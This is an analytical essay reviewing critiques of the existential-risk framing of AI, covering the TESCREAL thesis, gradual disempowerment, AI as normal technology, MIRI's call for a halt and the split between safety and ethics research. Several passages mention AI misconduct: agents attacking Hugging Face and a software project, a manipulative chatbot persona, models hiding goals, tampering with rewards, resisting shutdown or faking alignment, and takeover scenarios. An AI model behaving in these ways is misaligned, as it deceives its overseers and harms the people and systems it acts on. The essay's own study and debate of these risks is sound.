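Alexander's evidence refutes the claim that companies made up the danger for marketing. It has much less force against O'Sullivan, who is mainly concerned with how the warnings benefit the companies, because a sincere warning can raise a share price just as a cynical one can. One part of O'Sullivan's argument is now dated. He treats AGI as a promise that has been repeatedly postponed since the mid-twentieth century but has always seemed close enough to justify investment. However, Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes AI going from chatbots in 2024 to proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

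### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known version of the ideological critique in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. They argue that so many people treat AGI as an obvious goal because of a "bundle" of seven overlapping ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL.

| Ideology | Main idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology |
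| Extropianism | A libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s, committed to boundless progress |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence will transform the world, and people should help bring that about |
| Cosmism (its modern form) | Humans will merge with machines and spread through the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better (the movement around LessWrong) |
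| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and argument to do the most good |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's own research institute, traces the values of the TESCREAL ideologies to Anglo-American eugenics. Early eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. Later transhumanists instead wanted individuals to choose enhancements for themselves or their children. Gebru and Torres argue that the AGI project inherits the hope of creating superior beings, along with old prejudices about race, class and disability. They also argue that companies use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

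Critics can cite Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, in which he listed the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children, although he concluded that other developments would overtake any such effect. They can also cite a 1996 email, for which he apologised in 2023, that contained a racial slur and a claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

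The usual reply is that this is guilt by association. The writer Ozy Brennan objected in *Asterisk* that the acronym turns different philosophies into a single movement. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh compared it to a conspiracy theory and argued that some of the seven ideologies contradict one another. Gebru and Torres do allow for variety. Globaia's digest of their paper notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views and that many people working on AI are unaware of the connection.

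An idea's origins also don't determine whether it is true. Ronald Fisher, who made the p-value a standard tool of science, was a eugenicist, but researchers rightly judge p-values by whether they work. The history is still a good reason to look for inherited assumptions. Possible examples are the ranking of minds on a single scale of intelligence and Bostrom's view that a peaceful world without further technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. People can examine both on their merits, and someone who rejects both can still fear extinction. Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, who are unlikely to be transhumanists, signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

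Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, uses the TESCREAL bundle to explain why AI's boosters and doomsayers seem so alike. Both expect superintelligence to bring either utopia or ruin, but they disagree about which is more likely. This explanation fits the founders of the AI companies well, since several of them read Yudkowsky or Bostrom before they began building AI.

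The paper's argument against building AGI does not depend on this history. Engineers test a system by specifying what it is for and the conditions in which it must work, then checking that it does. An AGI is supposed to do almost anything, so nobody can write such a specification or show that the system is safe. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, reports that the paper recommends researchers build well-scoped systems for particular tasks instead.

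Developers can reply that they test general models for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Those tests can find a danger but can't rule out others. This limit matters more for a system able to take over, and Gebru and Torres come close to Yudkowsky's view that nobody should build one. They disagree with him about whether such a system is possible, and about whether alignment research is a serious field or a cover for the project of building it.

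### Assumptions that suit the companies

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, present a critique with no need of eugenics. The paper sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but see three faults in longtermist arguments about AI:

- **Determinism.** People start from the assumption that AGI is coming and ask how to align it, when they could ask whether to build it and who should decide.
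- **False precision.** Calculations of expected value turn guesses into numbers that look like measurements.
- **An illusion of neutrality.** Everyone opposes extinction, so the aim seems to stand above politics. But the method gives little weight to dignity and rights, because these are hard to multiply.

The charge of determinism applies to Altman, who told Musk that almost nothing could stop AI, but not to MIRI or the people who have called for a ban. The objection to counting enormous numbers of future people does little to weaken arguments that count only people now alive.

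Loi and colleagues also accuse longtermists of overlooking slower paths to catastrophe. In their view, human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a later threat. They consider this scenario as plausible as a takeover by misaligned AI, but concede that empirical research would be needed to establish how common or serious such a bias is.

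They add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe if the AI stays under control and nobody will be left to care about them if it doesn't. This argument is less persuasive than it was in 2025, because proposals to limit superintelligence now include powers to block training. But it still applies to the claim that alignment research should be organised around existential risk, since a company can fund that research, publish the results and keep building, while a prohibition would end its main business. O'Sullivan similarly objects that making "alignment" the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political.

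### A community that checks its own work

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues asked how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group of experts produces knowledge and decides what to accept. In particle physics, for example, it includes huge collaborations and an agreed statistical threshold for announcing a discovery. Ahmed and colleagues' descriptive study covered four parts of the community's life: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

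They conclude that the community's recruitment and its research strengthen each other. They imagine a student who reads *Superintelligence* in a university club, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI safety, joins a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers posted on the same forums. Donations support this process. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many of the community's organisations and projects until his exchange went bankrupt that November. By then members were working in technology companies, universities and policy organisations.

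The design of a forum can reinforce agreement. *From Paperclips to Bombs* describes how LessWrong's moderators review every newcomer's first contribution by hand, and how members vote posts up or down, with their votes counting for more as they earn approval. Members who are already well regarded therefore have more influence over what others read. In the survey figures it cites, 63.9 per cent of members accepted consequentialist ethics, which judges acts by their results. The same system also filters out a lot of nonsense, so it could make the forum's views either more or less accurate.

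The community has also paid for criticism. In 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its estimates of the risk from AI, though its own staff would have judged whether an argument had done so.

Sympathetic writers make some of the same complaints. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working outside academia, researchers escaped its baggage but may also have lost some of its strengths. *What just happened?*, an essay from inside the community, is harsher. It criticises the community's "lack of criticism of AGI companies until recently" and its unwillingness to challenge powerful institutions. This admission is serious because outsiders were relying on the community to recognise a dangerous company.

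Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not study rival communities in depth, so their work can't show that AI safety is more closed than other fields. Economists also circulate papers before review, and their students depend on a few senior people for jobs. The critics have their own network too. Tech Policy Press's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* mentions that Ahmed's study and the TESCREAL paper appeared in the same special issue. A better test would be whether the AI safety community's predictions prove correct and whether outsiders who check its results agree with them.

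Its political influence is also easy to exaggerate. Loi and colleagues point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before he became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. According to *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024), the resulting 2024 roadmap made headlines for its emphasis on innovation, although it had a section on risks.

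Alexander's reply answers this critique only in part. Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano are independent of the companies they left, but both belong to the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The views of the surveyed academics are better evidence for the reply, because most of them are outside that community. The mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning of "the dominance of the machine", quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, is also better evidence, because it came decades before the community had a forum or a funder.

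### Motives and testimony

A bad motive doesn't affect whether an argument is sound. If an executive argues that a system will resist being switched off, anyone can examine the premises, regardless of the executive's financial interest. But people often have to take someone's word, and then motive matters because it affects how likely the person would be to say the same thing if it were false.

Critics go too far when they expose an executive's motive for warning about AI and conclude that the danger is imaginary. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and an executive warns you that it is. If executives would give this warning 90 per cent of the time when the danger was real and 30 per cent of the time when it wasn't, you should raise your estimate to 25 per cent. If warnings were so good for business that executives would give them 90 per cent of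 the time whether or not the danger was real, your estimate should stay at 10 per cent rather than fall.

Ball argues that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators, but this depends on the subject. Hubinger runs Anthropic's alignment research, which makes him a more reliable source on that work. His job gives him no inside knowledge of how likely AI is to kill everyone, and Ball is right that interviewers should have asked how he reached his estimate. People who resign and give up a fortune prove that they are sincere, but they may still be wrong about the risk.

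Advice about who should build superintelligence needs the most caution. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take alignment seriously to be as far ahead as possible, use their lead for safety research, and release a superintelligence only just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum and longtime admirer of Alexander, replies that this is functionally the same as an openly domineering plan to win the race. The plans differ at the end, when the careful company is supposed to stop and do research. Until then both companies would behave the same way, so the public would have to trust the careful one to stop or have the power to force it to.

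## Other ways to organise work on the dangers of AI

Some critics are very worried about AI but think alignment research is the wrong thing to organise the response around. Some expect it to come too late, or even to hasten a catastrophe. Others think AI could do irreparable damage while obeying its users. Still others doubt that a sudden takeover will happen and would rather make society sturdier against misuse and accidents.

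### The power a superintelligence confers

In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, argues that people worry too much about an artificial superintelligence (ASI) escaping control and too little about the power it would give to anyone who used it. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking for a virus that spreads like measles, kills like Ebola and passes between people before they have symptoms. Aum Shinrikyo, a real doomsday cult, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and its leaders tried to start the apocalypse themselves. According to one historian, police found enough sarin in the cult's possession to kill over four million people. Its attacks killed only dozens, partly because the cult was incompetent, and a superintelligence could give such a group the skill it lacked.

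A well-aligned system would refuse to help, but Nielsen thinks this protection would not last, because armies, open-source developers and people who dislike censorship would build systems that do help. Existing safeguards are also cheap to remove. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who retrained an open model for a few hundred dollars and made it far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus.

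Nielsen fears that some cheap, simple technology, which he calls a "recipe for ruin", could end humanity. Bostrom called the idea that such a technology exists the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nobody knows of one yet, but mirror bacteria are a candidate. These would be artificial organisms whose molecules are mirror images of the natural ones, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Many of the scientists working towards mirror life recently stopped and published a warning about it. A superintelligence might quickly find recipes for ruin that people would take centuries to discover, or would never discover.

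On this view, much alignment research does harm as well as good. Customers will pay for a model that does what they ask, so research that makes models obedient also makes them profitable and speeds the arrival of dangerous abilities. Nielsen argues that the market will supply this kind of safety by itself but will not stop dangerous technologies from spreading. He would rather see people work on limiting that spread, and points to three existing programmes. Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin's "d/acc" favours defences that don't depend on a central authority, and Nielsen's own "coceleration" means advancing safety along with capability.

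The obvious reply to Nielsen is that no good outcome is possible without alignment. Once a superintelligence exists, people's survival will depend on it, and better vaccines won't protect them if it sets out to kill them. It could take over using ordinary robots and infrastructure, without any "recipe for ruin". The kind of defences Nielsen favours may only delay a catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence could recognise dangerous technologies early, refuse to develop them and help to defend against them.

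This reply shows that alignment is necessary, but not that it is enough. If many groups can build a superintelligence, aligning one superintelligence protects everybody only if it can restrain the others, and whoever controlled it would then have enormous power. Nielsen's argument is persuasive about research that makes a product more useful, which companies would pay for anyway. It is much weaker against research on detecting a model's hidden goals, which may give a company a reason not to release the model.

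### When smaller harms add up

Ord wrote that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and proposes an accumulative alternative, in which AI could do many smaller kinds of damage that gradually weaken society, until society collapses permanently after an event it might once have survived.

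The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes the mechanism from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A fault begins in a small part of the system, such as a program that trades shares, and spreads to whatever depends on that part. Some effects reinforce themselves. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Eventually the whole system may reach a threshold and change abruptly.

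She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, and hackers can get into homes through mirrors and refrigerators. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments have lost the trust of their citizens and of one another, so they can't organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

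Kasirzadeh would have separate bodies monitor AI's effects in each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She would keep central oversight of the most advanced AI, because the decisive hypothesis may also be true. Safety researchers would study how social harms compound as closely as how a superintelligence might fail, so work on propaganda or surveillance could count as work on existential risk.

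The best objection to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how Covid-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic does show how fast trouble can spread, but most economies were growing again within a year or two. Her account explains how AI could contribute to a global catastrophe, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which is what would make the catastrophe existential. She acknowledges that researchers still need to test the hypothesis with simulations and find the critical thresholds.

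### Losing influence to obedient machines

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could permanently lose power even if society doesn't collapse and AI systems do as they are told. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today because they depend on people. Voting and consumer choice help, but employers also need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill all these roles better and more cheaply, institutions would have much less reason to give people what they want.

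The economic step begins with competition, because a firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. Wages now make up about 60 per cent of the American economy, and consumer spending, much of it funded by wages, about 70 per cent. Suppose the economy grew tenfold while the share going to wages fell from 60 to 10 per cent. Workers as a group would earn two-thirds more, but their share of total income would be a sixth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. People might live well while businesses increasingly served other customers, including AI systems. The disempowerment would become absolute if AI companies outbid people for land and energy, so that many could no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also models this step, and places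 much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

Culture has so far needed people to pass it on, so a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas to one another would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data for later models. Models from other companies then adopted the same character after a few lines of prompting.

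The political step resembles what happens in some oil states, where a government that lives on oil revenue needs little from its citizens and so has less reason to listen to them. Taxes on AI companies could have the same effect everywhere. Until now, even dictators have needed police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order to shoot. Automated security forces would not refuse, and automated surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

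Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. The companies can also spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising against the tax. Yet every AI system may still be doing exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems would not prevent these losses.

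Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure people's loss of influence first, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to follow. They also suggest taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions, and AI delegates that represent people's interests. They concede that restrictions would mostly be stopgaps, because any country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that didn't. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of influence.

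Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues both describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. The feedback loops they describe only make things worse, whereas people who see their jobs and rights disappearing usually organise. The campaigns against data centres suggest that people won't wait until AI has replaced them. But Jedlička thinks this resistance could itself bring major social conflict, perhaps before any very advanced AI arrives, just because people expect such AI to arrive.

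This objection makes a smooth decline unlikely, but it doesn't settle whether resistance would succeed. Strikes worked because employers needed the strikers. The case for gradual disempowerment is therefore strongest if AI can replace almost everyone, and people who wanted to resist would have to do so before that happened.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such a world is a long way off, if it comes at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools that people controlled. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* places their position between the view that AI is mainly hype and the view that it will become an autonomous power.

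Their main argument is that advances in AI take time to have an effect. A new method has little effect until somebody turns it into a product, and the product has little effect until organisations change how they work. American factories had electric power for decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. One study found that in August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. It estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 per cent, or about a quarter of an hour's extra output for each hour of use.

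Safety concerns slow adoption further. One company's tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The developers had trained it partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which an early-warning tool can't rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and similar institutions to remain cautious, and regulators to require them to.

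They recommend resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises four kinds of policy they propose:

- protecting democratic institutions and civil society;
- building the skills and legal powers that later defences will need;
- taking measures that help however AI develops;
- taking measures that make sense only if people stay in control of AI.

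Kapoor and Narayanan give practical examples in a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Governments could pay for AI to look for security holes in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids, and require companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Such measures would work whether or not the attacker used AI. But these measures need many agencies to cooperate, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government is bad at this.

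The economic evidence from 2026 supports them so far. Their essay cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who observed that growth has been average, unemployment is below 5 per cent, and employment and wages are rising even in some jobs that seemed easy to automate. These figures don't count against gradual disempowerment, because in the simple model that Kulveit and colleagues use, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before AI can do everything. *AI is not normal technology* similarly objects that a technology isn't normal just because its effects arrive gradually at first.

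Other evidence from 2026 is harder to reconcile with their view. AI companies can use their own models without waiting for hospitals or factories to change, and METR found that AI had probably already sped up Anthropic's research. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it. Yet neither the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents nor Claude Mythos 5's attack on a software project depended on the slow process of businesses adopting AI. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that criminals don't have to wait for that process either, so their case on misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

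It is not clear what would prove the view of AI as normal technology wrong. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) calls it a worldview that is almost a tautology, and warns readers not to adopt it merely because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. The warning is consistent with the argument for the view, which never depended on models being weak. But by the same reasoning, an impressive model wouldn't refute the view, and a government would want to know which events should make it change course.

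In a review for the online journal Jotwell, a legal scholar points out that their case against drastic measures does not apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### Asking for a halt

MIRI did more than any other organisation to start alignment research. It moved from building a community to mathematical theory in 2013, and then to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, but it no longer expects alignment research to succeed in time. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. Public reaction to ChatGPT had also made governments and voters more willing to discuss the danger. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the institute therefore made public communication and policy its top priority, though it still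 supports some technical research.

MIRI's objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (Duleba, 2024, *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*). Yudkowsky and Soares's book is part of that campaign. MIRI wants the halt to last until the world finds a realistic way forward, which could take far longer than the waiting periods of two or three months that Amodei proposes. Its position shows that one can accept the risk claim without putting alignment research first. MIRI is more certain of the danger than almost anyone, and for that reason it no longer treats alignment research as the main hope.

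Kapoor and Narayanan raise the most serious objection in a 2026 essay, although they aim it at attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading rather than at MIRI. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty works as well as it does because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. A government that wanted to keep control would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps even the movement of researchers. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these controls could all fail at once, and society would have neglected its other defences.

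One advantage of a halt over such schemes is that stopping companies from building the next generation of models is easier than recalling models that people have already copied, because training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. But this advantage shrinks as training becomes more efficient, so a halt lasting decades would need stricter and stricter limits. It would also need some way to end. If the aim is eventually to build superintelligence safely, somebody has to do alignment research during the halt, and they might make slow progress without access to stronger models.

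### The argument from human frailty

Some critics think that people are the real problem. AI endangers society, they say, when careless developers release it, credulous users trust it or criminals misuse it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, for example, blamed "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty and reconstruct it in roughly these steps:

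1. AI can pose an existential risk only if people fail in some way, whether through ignorance, recklessness or malice.
2. We can therefore reduce the risk by reducing those failings.
3. We already have other good reasons to reduce them.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Someone who accepted this would spend the money on better training for engineers, stronger regulators and rules that make careless companies pay. Much of that would plainly help. In the incident with the Chinese ship, better checking would have stopped aircraft from taking off because of something a chatbot made up.

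Swoboda and colleagues object that the first step is either incomplete or trivial. Research teams in different countries could each publish a harmless result, with a dangerous system becoming possible only when someone combines them. This could happen without any team being foolish or reckless, so the argument leaves out this kind of risk. A defender can answer that failing to foresee the combination was itself a human failing. But by that definition every technological accident comes from human frailty, and advice to reduce human frailty gives no practical guidance.

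The advice is useful only when it names particular failings, such as trusting a model because it passed its tests. To know that this failing matters, somebody has to study how a model might pass tests while hiding its goals, which is the research the argument was meant to make unnecessary. People may also be unable to overcome their limitations in time. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so completely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be badly wrong.

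### What each view would fund first

These proposals overlap more than the theories behind them. Although Nielsen thinks superintelligence is possible and Narayanan and Kapoor reject the concept, all three could support screening DNA orders. Few of the critics rank their proposals, so the third column of the table is partly inferred from their arguments.

| View | Main danger | What to fund first | Place of alignment research |
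|---|---|---|---|
| The existential-risk framing | A misaligned superintelligence | Alignment research | Central |
| Nielsen | Superhuman power in anyone's hands | Defences against cheap weapons of mass destruction | Reduces some risks but may speed up others |
| Kasirzadeh | Social harms that compound | Monitoring in every sector | Continues, alongside equal work on social harms |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions that no longer need people | Measuring how much influence people are losing | Not sufficient unless it extends to whole institutions |
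| Narayanan and Kapoor | Misuse, accidents and inequality | Security for hospitals, schools and power grids | Control of AI needs no technical breakthrough |
| MIRI | A misaligned superintelligence | A campaign for a worldwide halt | Continues, but will probably come too late |
| The argument from human frailty | Reckless, mistaken or malicious people | Training, regulation and oversight of people | Little need to study takeover scenarios |

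## Two research communities and the attempts to join them

Kasirzadeh proposes studying social harms and superintelligence together. This would require people from both AI safety and AI ethics, but they rarely collaborate. Three recent studies of research papers give some idea of how separate the two communities are.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that were mainly about safety or ethics, and drew a network that links any two researchers who have written a paper together.

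They then measured homophily, the tendency of people to work with others like themselves, as the share of links that join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. It was 83.1 per cent. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, it would be about 50 per cent, because the two groups are of similar size.

The result depends on how Roytburg and Miller classified researchers. They counted how many of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords each paper matched, then labelled researchers by their papers. Among researchers with at least two papers, 27 per cent matched only safety keywords, 22 per cent matched only ethics keywords, and 51 per cent matched both and so, by this measure, had already worked on both subjects. The published percentages are consistent only if every researcher counted was on one side or the other, so the calculation seems to have assigned these mixed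 researchers to a side.

The method itself also produces some of the homophily. The keywords in a shared paper count towards each co-author's label, so co-authors tend to get the same label whatever else they write. The keywords are also a rough guide. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" on the ethics list, so the label of a paper about explaining loan decisions could depend on which word its authors preferred. In a test on 225 papers, the keywords found most of the relevant ones but had false-positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller used a language model to remove irrelevant papers but still relied on keywords to tell safety from ethics.

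Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. The best-connected 1 per cent of researchers, about 46 people, were on 58.0 per cent of these chains, and Roytburg and Miller conclude that the connection between the two communities is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the same 1 per cent were still on 52.9 per cent of the chains. Most of the dependence on these people therefore arises because a few prolific researchers connect everyone, and has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

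The divide between safety and ethics researchers does make some difference. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one researcher from each group could reach each other within five steps, compared with 21.5 per cent when the labels were assigned at random. However, the figure for pairs of ethics researchers was even lower, at 15.0 per cent, so the ethics community is itself loosely connected.

### Four ways to treat the other field

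Researchers who never write together may still read and answer each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) looked for this kind of exchange in 3,555 papers published up to July 2025. The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of the two main AI ethics conferences. The safety papers come from a collection the pair had made earlier, from 35 organisations such as Anthropic and MIRI, and from individual researchers.

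A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Each paper falls into one of four modes, depending on whether it scored high (3 or 4) or low (1 or 2) on each scale. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

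| Mode | Engagement | Integration | What such a paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | Does not take up the other field's positions | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | Sets both fields' concerns side by side without discussing where they conflict | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | Discusses the disagreements and looks for common ground | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
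| Radical confrontation | High | Low | Rejects the other field's approach or tries to discredit it | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4 per cent of the total. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and one ethics paper warns policymakers against "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". The difference is statistically significant, but it is based on only 26 confrontational ethics papers and 6 confrontational safety papers. The study also leaves out social media and forums, where people may be much ruder.

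To check the language model, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves. They measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. This raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62, but the second comparison was not independent because they had seen the model's answers. The exact numbers in the three rare modes are therefore uncertain, though errors of this kind are very unlikely to overturn a majority of 95 per cent.

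The meaning of that majority is less clear. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from a simple lack of discussion. Someone who trains a robot arm not to hit people has no particular reason to discuss biased hiring. An ethics paper about training chatbots with human feedback also gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses AI safety as a field. The 95.4 per cent figure shows that researchers seldom argue with the other community, but the two communities may often be working on the same problems.

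### How much safety research is about superintelligence?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) assembled the earlier collection for *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers that they found by November 2023. They sorted the papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a program that misclassifies blurred photographs or learns from wrongly labelled ones. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", such as agents tampering with their own rewards, and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

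They conclude that AI safety continues the safety work engineers have long done on aircraft and power stations. They worry that presenting it as a project to prevent extinction could exclude researchers who have other reasons for doing it, mislead the public, and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general.

Their search favoured this result. They looked for papers on AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is the usual word for a program that copes with noisy data. They also left out LessWrong and most preprints, where much of the work on superintelligence appears. Their larger 2026 collection includes preprints from AI companies and safety organisations, and the balance there is less lopsided. Among its 1,780 safety papers, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted 120 on instrumental goals, 37 on self-improving AI, 34 on agents that resist being shut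 down and 33 on models that only pretend to be aligned. But they also counted 282 on poor modelling choices and 140 on inputs unlike the training data. (A paper could count under up to three headings.)

A paper's subject doesn't show why someone wrote or funded it, either. The 2017 paper on learning from human feedback dealt with video games and simulated robots, but its introduction also presented the work as a step towards addressing concerns about misaligned AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda openly about existential risk, says that no other technical agenda its authors knew of discussed that risk at length.

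If AI safety means everything that makes AI reliable, existential risk does not organise the field. The existential-risk framing has guided a smaller group of researchers, who have had wealthy funders and close ties to the leading companies. Defenders of the framing can accept this, because they claim that it organises alignment research, not every attempt to make software dependable. But not everyone who works on AI safety is worried about extinction.

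### A teenager's question

Papers that engage with the other field often discuss how AI should learn human values. About 31 per cent of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and people's preferences, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. Reward models, which learn to score answers from people's choices, appear in 25 per cent of the bridging papers, 38 per cent of the confrontational ones and 10 per cent of the disengaged ones.

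Suppose a girl asks a chatbot whether to tell her religious parents that she has lost her faith. During training, 60 per cent of raters preferred an answer advising her to tell them, and 40 per cent preferred one advising her to wait until she has left home. To predict that split, the reward model has to score the first answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the chatbot learns only to earn the highest score, it will give the first answer every time.

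The reward model would learn the same 0.41 points if all the raters were unsure and each leaned slightly towards the first answer, so its score doesn't distinguish raters who firmly disagree from raters who are undecided.

A safety researcher would ask whether training has given the chatbot the raters' preference or only taught it to produce answers they like. To find out, the researcher might test for flattery, hidden goals or a change in behaviour when the chatbot detects no sign of a test. But a chatbot could pass all these tests and still give millions of teenagers the moral views of a few hundred raters from one country.

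An ethics researcher would ask who the raters were, how the company treated them, and whether 60 per cent of them should decide for everyone. In some families, telling the parents could put the girl in danger. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, shows how much it matters whose values a model follows. She put questions from an international survey to a Google language model and compared its answers with people's. Asked whether it would object to having homosexual neighbours, the model answered most like people in Russia and Vietnam, and least like people in the Netherlands.

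However, choosing values fairly doesn't put them into the model. Even if the company recruited a perfectly representative panel and let it deliberate for a month, the chatbot might learn only to tell the panel's members what they wanted to hear.

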